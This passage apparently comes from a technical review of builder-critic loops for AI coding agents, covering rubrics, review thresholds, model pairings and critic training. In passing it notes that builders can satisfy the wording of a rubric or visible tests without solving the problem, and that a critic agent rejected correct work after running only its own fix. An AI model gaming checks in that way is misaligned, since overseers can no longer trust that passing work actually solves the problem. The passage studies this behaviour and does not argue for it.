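Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics as a way of choosing between finished patches. Two small models each wrote 16 patches for every issue in SWE-bench Verified, and each method selected one. The table gives the share of issues for which the selected patch passed the hidden tests:

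| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Agent-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct judgment of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

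The rubrics beat the next best method by 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points. They were also cheaper than the two other methods that had an agent study the project. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for agent-written tests and $0.74 for an agent's own fix.

The choice of model mattered more for writing the rubric than for grading with it. On the Qwen3-Coder patches, rubrics written by Sonnet 4.5 led to a success rate of about 54%, compared with about 43% for rubrics written by Qwen3-32B. Replacing the cheapest grader, GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting raised the rate only from 52.6% to 55.0%. A limited budget is therefore better spent on a strong model for writing the rubric.

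When the same model wrote rubrics without access to the project, the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. One such rubric required a change to the "code paths handling relational operators", while the rubric written with access to the code specified the class to change and the method to add.

Precise criteria help the grader, but they can rule out a good solution. For an issue in Django, a web framework, one criterion limited changes to 13 particular lines of a file. Even fixes by the projects' own developers sometimes lost marks because the rubric was too strict about where the change belonged.

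In other cases the rubric caught errors that the hidden tests missed. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashed when a user saved a figure that contained a smaller inset chart. One patch stopped the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. It passed the hidden tests, but the layout of the saved figure now ignored the inset. The rubric caught this because it required the inset to keep its correct size and position.

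Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify such objections on a sample of 100 issues. Among patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful and the other 46% as redundant, overly specific or otherwise mistaken.

A bad criterion would probably do more harm in a builder-critic loop than in choosing between finished patches, because it can make the builder rewrite code that was already right rather than only lower the rank of a good patch. The builder may also satisfy the wording of a criterion without solving the problem, much as the agents in *Building to the Test* did with visible tests. Someone should review the rubric before the first round and remove any criterion that prescribes an implementation without a good reason.

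### Reading the code against the requirements

Plain reading needs the least preparation, and current models do it well on short programs. Jin and Chen found that models wrongly rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, using the same programs and scoring, and the rates were 14.9% and 20.3%.

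Many of those rejections were justified. After Farrag corrected the labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when the critic gave only a verdict, compared with the 5.9% given earlier for an explanation and fix. The false acceptance rate was about the same either way. In a loop, the explanation and fix are usually worth the extra false rejections because the builder needs to know what to repair. In an evaluation by model judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the actual bug.

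By reading the code, reviewers also found faults that the tests had missed. Farrag systematically checked the supposedly correct programs that reviewers had rejected and found 39 more with real defects. In 29 of them, a reviewer had already named the defect. Many of the faults appeared only with extremely large or small numbers, which a test suite can easily leave out.

Farrag also tried giving the reviewers the results of running the examples printed in each requirement. With the corrected labels, this had no clear effect on false rejection. A likely reason is that the printed examples are ordinary cases, which even a faulty program often handles correctly. A critic that chooses its own inputs could look for harder cases.

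### Instructions for a critic that can run code

In a smaller trial, Farrag let a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6.2 Astra, run programs while it reviewed them. It had to give a verdict, an explanation and a fix. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). Some of those 26 may contain real defects, because this trial used labels from before the final corrections.

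The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the submitted program only once. All 171 reviews ended in rejection.

Running the fix can show that it works, but not that the original program was wrong, because a correct original would pass the same test. The agent could have checked whether the original was wrong, but it almost never did.

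The trial does not show that running code caused the false rejections. Six models without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs, but one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, rejected 16.8%. The high rate may therefore have more to do with OpenAI's models than with the tools. Even so, the logs suggest several instructions for a critic:

1. Run the submitted program, unchanged, before writing any fix.
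2. For each fault, report the input, the result that the requirement calls for and the result that the program gave.
3. Test a proposed fix in a separate copy, using the input that made the original fail.
4. If no input makes the program fail, report the concern as a suspicion and do not reject the work on that basis alone.

The fourth rule needs an exception for requirements that cannot be tested by running the program, such as a ban on changing certain files. For those, the critic can cite the relevant lines.

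Farrag did not test such instructions, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave similar ones to a critic running on Qwen3.7-Plus in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. The critic first turned the task into a weighted checklist and considered where a solution that looked right could still be wrong. It then had to check every item by running the software, which it was not allowed to modify. Builders' success rates rose on average, but the experiment did not separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of simply having a critic.

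In one task, the builder had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. The builder tested the pattern on lines in which the address came first, and it found the date in all of them. The critic tried a line with the date first, found no match and reported the line. The builder corrected the pattern, which then passed the hidden tests.

Another builder translated an old accounting program from COBOL to Python and found that the two versions gave the same results on its own tests. The critic tried a transaction that took an account below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original left out, which made the record one character too long. The builder reproduced the fault, changed how the program wrote the number, and passed.

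## Choosing which model builds and which one reviews

A team with two models can let either one build and the other review, use one model for both roles, or skip the review. The best choice depends on how often the builder's drafts are already right, how many wrong drafts the review fixes and how many right ones it breaks. A reviewer that helps one builder can therefore harm another.

### When a review raises the pass rate

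Let p be the pass rate before the review, F the fix rate and B the break rate. Adding p to both sides of Zhang's formula gives the pass rate after the review:

new pass rate = p(1 − B) + (1 − p)F

This exceeds p only if (1 − p)F is larger than pB. Collecting the terms in p gives the condition:

p < F ÷ (F + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold pass rate above which review makes a builder's results worse instead of better. In the earlier example from Farrag's data, the threshold was 98.2%, so the review helped at 90% and did harm at 99%.

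*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the condition as a minimum fix rate. The share of wrong programs the review fixes (F) must exceed the share of right programs it breaks (B) multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the builder's pass rate before review. The multiplier is 3 when p is 75% and 19 when p is 95%. At 95%, a review that breaks more than one in 19 right programs lowers the pass rate even if it fixes every wrong one. With a strong builder, it is therefore more important for the reviewer to leave right programs alone than to find every fault.

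Swapping two models' roles can change both how often wrong answers are corrected and how often right ones are spoiled. Reitich had one small model write worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and another solve the same problems with those solutions in view. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The thresholds are 59% for Llama and 93% for Mistral. The same arithmetic applies here as in a review, although neither model had to criticise the other's work.

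Pass rates before and after a review are not enough to calculate F and B. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before it reviewed them and 183 afterwards. As Reitich points out, it could have spoiled as few as 8 right answers while correcting none of the wrong ones, or as many as 17 while correcting all nine.

### Why repeated rounds level off

Suppose that F and B stay constant and that every draft goes through every round. Subtracting F/(F + B) from both sides of the formula shows how the gap between the pass rate and the threshold changes:

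gap after a round = (1 − F − B) × gap before it

Unless both rates are 0% or both are 100%, the gap shrinks towards zero. The threshold for a single review is therefore also the limit of repeated reviews, whatever the starting pass rate. With a fix rate of 40% and a break rate of 5%, the limit is 88.9%:

| Pass rate at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
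| 60% | 73.0% | 80.1% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| 98% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 89.3% |

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit for models that revise their own answers. Their predicted curve closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still approached the same value. In each round the model received only the question and its latest answer, which is simpler than a loop in which a critic sends detailed reports.

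In other experiments the rates do change, partly because models fix the easy faults first. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let models repair short Python programs after seeing the error from a failed test. Models stopped editing a program once it passed, so the break rate was zero and each round's fix rate can be calculated from the published pass rates. On 257 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 63% of the failing programs in the first repair round, then 38%, 19% and 6% of those still failing in the next three. The pass rate after four repair rounds was 93.8%. It would have been 99% if the fix rate had stayed at 63%.

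Using a different model to revise may not make later rounds more useful. In experiments with up to five passes, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revisions after the first added almost no new information, whether the same model or a different one made them.

The break rate also changes from one repair round to the next. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) measured how often repairs to infrastructure code, the scripts that configure servers and cloud services, made a previously passing check fail. The rate was 22.8% in the first round, 26.6% in the second, 29.5% in the third and 20.8% in the fifth.

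Whether the starting program is correct can also affect the results of repeated review. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, repeatedly search C++ contest programs for bugs, with no tests and no record of earlier edits. When it rewrote whole files and started from correct programs, its fix rate was 4.0% and its break rate 16.5%, which implies that about 20% of programs would be correct in the long run. When it started from incorrect programs, the rates were 10.1% and 7.3%, which implies 58%. Some runs switched endlessly between a correct version and an incorrect one.

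Most builder-critic loops stop editing a program once the critic approves it. This prevents later edits from breaking correct programs, but it also leaves wrongly approved programs unfixed, so the final pass rate can be above or below F/(F + B). The formula is most reliable for a single review, where F and B are simple counts.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 in each role

Xiang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which model should build and which should review. They paired Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The problems appeared after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the answers.

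Each model wrote a Python solution to every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It returned either the original program or a corrected version. There was only one round of review, and the builder did not revise its draft afterward.

| Builder | Reviewer | Pass rate | Cost per task | Time per task | Failures fixed | Passes broken | Corrected p-value |
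|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.226 | 86.2 s | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.389 | 135.8 s | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 1.000 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.382 | 118.0 s | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.190 | 38.5 s | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.312 | 67.9 s | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.443 | 112.4 s | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 0.001 |

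Each p-value comes from comparing a reviewed condition with the same builder working alone, and is corrected for the number of comparisons. A small p-value means that a difference at least this large would be unlikely if the review had no effect.

When Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 of 33 failures (78.8%) and broke 5 of 83 passes (6.0%). At those rates, review raises the pass rate if the builder starts below a threshold of 0.788 ÷ (0.788 + 0.060), or about 93%. GPT-5.5 started well below that, at 71.6%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7, it fixed 3 of 10 failures (30%) and broke 13 of 106 passes (12.3%). Those rates give a threshold of about 71%, and Opus 4.7 already passed 91.4%. Even if GPT-5.5 had fixed all ten failures, the pair would have passed fewer programs than Opus 4.7 alone because GPT-5.5 broke 13.

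How often GPT-5.5 fixed or broke drafts as a reviewer depended heavily on which model wrote them. It fixed 64% of its own failing drafts and broke 7% of its passing ones. At those rates, review raises the overall pass rate only if fewer than about 90% of drafts already pass. GPT-5.5 fixed a smaller share of Opus 4.7's failing drafts, likely because the problems Opus 4.7 failed were harder. A reviewer's results with one builder therefore don't reliably predict its results with another.

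Opus 4.7 alone passed 91.4% of problems at $0.226 a task, while the best mixed pair passed 89.7% at $0.443. The difference is only two problems, too few to show that working alone is more accurate, but the pair cost almost twice as much and took 26 seconds longer. On tasks like these, a team that can use the stronger model as its builder has no reason to pay for a weaker builder and a strong reviewer.

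If the team has to build with GPT-5.5, both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 itself are worth considering as the reviewer. Opus 4.7's review cost about $1.40 for each additional problem solved, after subtracting the ones it broke. GPT-5.5's review of its own work cost about $0.95 and added less than half as much time as Opus 4.7's.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.7 checked more while writing, which would fit its longer drafting time and leave less for a reviewer to find. They also note that Opus 4.7 was the stronger model, so its success as a reviewer fits Olausson and colleagues' earlier result that feedback from a stronger model helps most. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't separate the benefit of a stronger reviewer from that of a different one. The two mixed pairs had 104 and 96 passes, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.144).

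The counts include one fix in which Opus 4.7 only removed the formatting marks around GPT-5.5's code. Those marks had stopped the scoring program from reading the code. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such repairs look the same in the scores as corrections to the reasoning. On another problem, GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.7's working method for finding medians with a different data structure, and the new version failed. When reviewing its own work, GPT-5.5 deleted a check that had handled an unusual case.

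Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to rewrite whole solutions while Opus 4.7 repairs one part. They did not count rewrites, and their list of cases credits GPT-5.5 with the careful local repair they use as an example of Opus 4.7's work. The instructions may have encouraged unnecessary changes, because they asked for "inefficiencies" as well as bugs and required a finished program every time, without first asking whether the draft needed a change. A critic that only reports faults might break fewer programs.

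### A different model or a fresh copy

Using the same model as builder and critic is simpler, and the critic still gets a fresh context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared this setup with review by another company's model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models then looked for the errors.

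Song scored each review with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that matched a planted error. A fresh copy of Opus 4.6 averaged 28.6 and GPT-5.4 averaged 32.3, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored 24.0. On code alone, the fresh copy scored higher than GPT-5.4, 40.7 to 37.2, mainly because fewer of its reports were wrong. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 and the fresh copy scored 24.5. Song did not test the code or tutorial differences for significance.

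The models found partly different errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (corrected p = 0.006). But on the 29 pieces where two GPT-5.4 reviews were available, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Opus 4.6 reviews may therefore come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from combining different models.

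Opus 4.6's reviews also survive only as transcriptions, with no raw output to check them against. The program that matched reports to errors searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of Opus 4.6's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program may therefore have missed some correct reports, which would make the fresh copy look worse than it was.

A reviewer from another company can also introduce errors from its own training. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false reports by the outside models to this cause, and 136 of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. The classification relied on keywords, but it suggests giving the critic current documentation for any library released after its training data ended.

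Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, followed the review through to the final answer, on mathematics rather than code. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. Three models then reviewed the same answers, and Flash-Lite revised each rejected answer once:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
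|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The copy of the builder's own model found the most errors, but it also rejected 18 of 52 right answers. The builder, Flash-Lite, kept its answer after 15 of those rejections and changed it to a wrong one after the other three. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen below 52%. The break rate therefore depends on how readily the builder changes its answers as well as on the critic.

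The gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant and the gain from self-review was not, but the two gains did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.238). Tanveer also counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were empty or unreadable as acceptances, which lowers both of its rejection rates. The result is clearer for the weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself. Its reviews doubled the token use without changing a single answer. A cheap model from another family is a poor choice if it can't judge the task, although special training, covered in the next section, can make a small model a better critic.

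### Errors that models share

The case for using a different model as the reviewer depends on it making different mistakes from the builder. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

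Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models weaker than the grader scored higher than they deserved, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. The effect was especially large for models from the same company. These results come from multiple-choice questions, which have few possible wrong answers. Programs can fail in many more ways, so the 60% figure does not carry over to code.

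Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate how often two models err from how much their errors coincide. If the models accept shares a and b of a set of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims that both accept = ab + r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. Both accept 4% of false claims by chance and another 5.8% because of the correlation, for a total of 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%. Using models that each accept 15% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

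The correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for same-family and mixed-family pairs of models. They tested 15 openly available models on simple true-or-false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. A second way of reading the verdicts reversed the order, with 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

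Choosing a critic from another company therefore protects less than choosing an accurate one. However, the two models in the experiment judged the same claims independently, and Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that models may make the same errors more often when one checks the other's output. The overlap may be greatest when a model reviews its own output, so there is still a reason to prefer a different model when two candidates are equally accurate. TeamBench, discussed later, also tested teams that mix providers.

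Sometimes the shared error comes from the specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that when independently written programs keep failing in the same place, that part of the specification may be hard to interpret. In that case, it is better to rewrite that part than to try another critic.

### Models that favour their own output

A model may judge a fault more leniently in its own work, even if it is able to recognise the fault. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises research in which models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text, and models that recognised it more reliably also favoured it more. The preference grew when a model repeatedly refined its own output.

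Models do not always favor their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one benchmark the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. Tanveer's self-reviewer was also too harsh on right answers. Most research on self-preference concerns the quality of written text, where a judge can prefer a familiar style. Such preferences have less influence on a critic that has to name an input and the wrong result it produces.

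How the harness presents the work can matter as much as which model reviews it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but fail to fix the same error in their own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling work as the judge's own or another's can also distort its judgment in either direction. A critic that uses the same model as the builder therefore needs a prompt that doesn't identify which model wrote the code, as well as a fresh context.

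### Measuring a pair

Because the rates belong to a particular builder, reviewer and kind of task, published figures can only narrow the choice. A team can measure its own candidates in four steps:

1. Run the builder alone on a sample of the team's real tasks, score each draft with hidden tests and save it.
2. Give the same saved drafts to each candidate reviewer, so that differences in the drafts don't affect the comparison.
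3. Score the software again after the review and the builder's edits, and count the fixes and breaks separately.
4. Calculate F/(F + B) and compare it with the builder's pass rate.

A strong builder produces few wrong drafts, which makes it hard to measure how often they get fixed. Opus 4.7 failed only ten of 116 problems, and three fixes out of ten are compatible with a true fix rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. At the same pass rate, a team would need around 580 tasks to collect 50 failures.

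Harder tasks produce failures faster, but the rates measured on them may not apply to easier tasks. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, predictions of accuracy at a single difficulty level were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points when they used rates averaged over all levels. Using rates measured separately for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points.

Changing what the reviewer sees also calls for a new measurement. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when it saw only the task and its program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral.

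## Training a model to be the critic

The critics described so far are general models following a prompt, but a team can also train a model to be a critic. Researchers have mostly trained small models, which are cheap to run but often criticise badly without training.

### What an untrained critic gets wrong

Some models approve almost everything they review. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the full records of 43,445 coding runs and asked it whether each run had solved its task. The model identified only 51 of the 14,704 runs that had failed their tests.

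Other models do raise objections, but not useful ones. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to comment on builders' work in progress. Only 43.4% of its comments followed the required format, and 19.3% contained invented commands. Of its 354 error reports, 330 were about missing verification, and they usually advised running a test script. On one task, the builder had not set up such a script, and it stopped correcting its own work and submitted a corrupted file.

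A likely reason is that general training gives a model much more practice at solving problems than at judging another agent's long attempt.

### Imitation and preference training

Training usually starts with imitation (supervised fine-tuning). A stronger model, the teacher, writes critiques of real coding runs. The student model receives the same runs as input, and training adjusts its parameters to make each token of the teacher's critique more probable. This teaches the student the format of a critique and how to recognize common kinds of error, but it can learn to sound like the teacher without matching its judgment.

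In preference training, the student writes several critiques of the same work, and a judge picks a better one and a worse one. Suppose a builder has run the same failing command four times. "Reconsider your approach" is correct but vague, while "stop repeating this command and read the error message" is something the builder can act on. If the judge prefers the second, training raises its probability relative to the first.

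The most common method, direct preference optimisation, increases this quantity for each pair:

log σ(β × (change for the better critique − change for the worse one))

Each change is the increase in a critique's log-probability since preference training began. β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

Some critics also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits critics whose output a program can check, for example by running a test.

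*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early trained critic from OpenAI. OpenAI trained it on human ratings of critiques, mostly of code in which contractors had planted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, though it also reported bugs that did not exist. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that by November 2025 an automated reviewer checked every internal pull request (proposed code change) at OpenAI, and that the same Codex model both wrote and reviewed code.

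### A small critic that guides a larger builder

Gandhi and colleagues trained critics to advise a builder while it works. They collected runs by two builders on 500 Python tasks. Every five steps, Claude Opus 4.6 checked the run so far for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and wrote one or two sentences of guidance. It was told not to include commands or code changes. One builder's runs produced 4,532 training examples, and the other's a similar number.

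Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were trained to imitate these critiques. In a sample, 67% of the teacher's critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's were broadly correct but too vague. The 4B model was therefore also given preference training. It wrote ten critiques at each point in a run, and Opus 4.6 chose the best and the worst. The pair was used for training only if the best critique was both correct and clear and the worst was not.

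In the tests on SWE-bench Verified, the critic spoke every 5 or 10 steps. It saw the task, the run so far and its own earlier advice. Each builder had at most 150 steps and $6 per task, with a limit of 60 seconds per command. After step 100, the harness told the critic how many steps the builder had used and asked it to favour submitting the work. The table gives the share of issues solved:

| Builder | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B critic, imitation only | 4B critic, both steps | 8B critic, imitation only |
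|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

The 4B critic with both kinds of training raised the results by 5.6 to 14.4 percentage points. With the better of the two trained critic sizes for each builder, the gains were 5.6 to 16.0 points, and all six were statistically significant. Gandhi and colleagues tried both intervals and reported the better result for each combination, which may slightly overstate the gains.

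The untrained critic shows how much of the gain comes from just interrupting the builder. It barely helped three of the builders and made GPT-OSS-120B worse, but it gave GLM-4.7-Flash more than half the gain that the trained 4B critic did. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36.0% of its runs alone and in 70.4% with the untrained critic, so part of the benefit probably came from getting it to submit a patch more often.

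On a Django task, a builder kept running a command that added another copy of the same method to a file. The trained critic pointed out the repetition and told the builder to rewrite the file another way. Ten steps later, the builder submitted a correct patch. On another task, the critic intervened 13 times, often with nearly the same advice, and the builder stopped acting on it.

The critic gives high-level guidance because a small model is unlikely to write better code than the builder. Opus 4.6 can write better code, and as the critic it raised Qwen3-32B's result to 26.8% with guidance alone and to 40.6% when it could also propose code. But in 23 of 50 sampled tasks, the builder copied more than 30% of its final patch from those proposals, so the critic was doing much of the building. The 8B critic did slightly worse when trained on such detailed critiques. With the two Qwen builders,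 the whole system cost $0.03 to $0.04 per task using the 8B critic, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 using Opus 4.6.

These gains may not carry over to other projects or stronger builders. The training and test tasks came from the same projects, although the issues were different. On 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, the 8B critic raised both Qwen builders' results by only 2.0 points. None of the six builders solved more than 21.6% of the issues alone. Current leading models solve far more, so they leave a critic fewer obvious mistakes to correct.

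### Judging a finished run

Hu and Chong trained their critic to read a whole run, decide whether it had solved the task and explain why. For the imitation step, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed run on the same issue and wrote down what made the difference, producing 10,390 examples. Reinforcement learning then used more than 100,000 further runs without explanations. The critic received +1 if its verdict agreed with the tests and −1 otherwise.

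| Critic | Accuracy | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 57% | 0.1% | 85% |
| After imitation | 66% | 33% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 15% | 36% |
| Approving every run | 66% | 0% | 100% |

The untrained model's accuracy is lower than its two error rates suggest because unreadable answers counted as wrong. About two thirds of the runs were successful, so a critic that approved everything would have matched the model's accuracy after imitation. Imitation got the model to reject work, but the model then rejected a third of the successful runs. Reinforcement learning more than halved those false rejections and hardly changed the false acceptances.

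The final critic still approves more than a third of failed runs, and 31% of its rejections are wrong. On one of the three sources of test tasks, its accuracy was 62%, while approving every run would have scored 68%. All the runs came from one builder in one harness. Hu and Chong have not yet tested whether a builder can use the critic's explanations to repair its work, so the effect on a loop's pass rate is unknown.

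### Learning to write tests that expose faults

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, trained a critic to write a test for each issue and accepted the builder's patch if it passed that test. The critic, running on Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, is given the issue and the unrepaired project but not the builder's patch. It has five attempts to write a test that fails on the unrepaired project. The harness then locks the test, and the builder can revise its patch up to five times. The run ends as soon as the patch passes.

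A test can fail on broken code for the wrong reason, for example because it demands behaviour that nobody requested. During training, the harness therefore also ran each test on the developers' own fix and on up to eight other patches already known to be right or wrong. The reward depends on the test's balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

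| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Test passes on the unrepaired project or fails on the developers' fix | 0 |
| Test handles both correctly, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Test handles both correctly, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just below 1 | 0.5 |
| Test handles both correctly, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

If a test accepts all four correct patches but rejects only two of four incorrect ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and its reward is 0.2. A critic gets little reward for writing tests that any plausible patch will pass. Unnecessarily long runs received half the usual reward.

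The critic was trained first to imitate 5,000 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then with reinforcement learning. Before training, it wrote a test that failed on the unrepaired project and passed on the developers' fix for 22.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Imitation raised that share to 39.6%, and doubling the number of examples brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%.

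Tao and colleagues then gave the tests to two versions of the builder, which ran on the same Qwen model. One was untrained. The other had learned both to solve issues and to revise its patches after a failed test. These are the shares of issues solved, averaged over three runs:

| Who wrote the tests | Untrained builder | Trained builder |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained critic | 57.3% | 64.6% |
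| Trained critic | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the issue | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The untrained critic's tests made both builders worse, but after the critic was trained, its tests helped. The trained pair's solve rate was 11.4 points higher than that of the untrained builder alone, but 7.1 of those points came from training the builder to write better first versions and 4.3 from the tests and revisions. The pair also used more computation than the builder alone.

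GPT-5.6-sol wrote sound tests for 87.8% of the issues without special training, and its tests helped the builders a little more than the trained critic's did. A team that can afford a strong general model as its critic may therefore gain little from training a small one. When GPT-5.6-sol was both builder and critic, the tests raised its result from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, perhaps because issues there often require several behaviours and the critic's test focuses on one.

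The critic's skill also varied between programming languages. After training on Python alone, it wrote sound tests for 66.7% of the Rust issues but only 2.4% of the Java issues.

### Choosing between candidates and rewarding a builder

Gandhi and colleagues' critic guides the builder during its work. A trained critic can instead rank finished candidates and keep the best one. It then doesn't need to explain faults well enough for a builder to fix them, but at least one candidate has to be correct. A critic can also supply part of the reward during a builder's training, so its judgments affect the builder's later work even if the critic is no longer running.

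In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to score finished work, using records from real users of the coding agent OpenHands. When the code from a piece of work could be traced to a merged pull request, they labelled its success by how many of the agent's lines survived in the final version. Only 4% of about 152,000 pieces of work had such a label. To use the rest, they had another model mark each piece for 24 signs of trouble, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user, and trained the critic to predict these as well.

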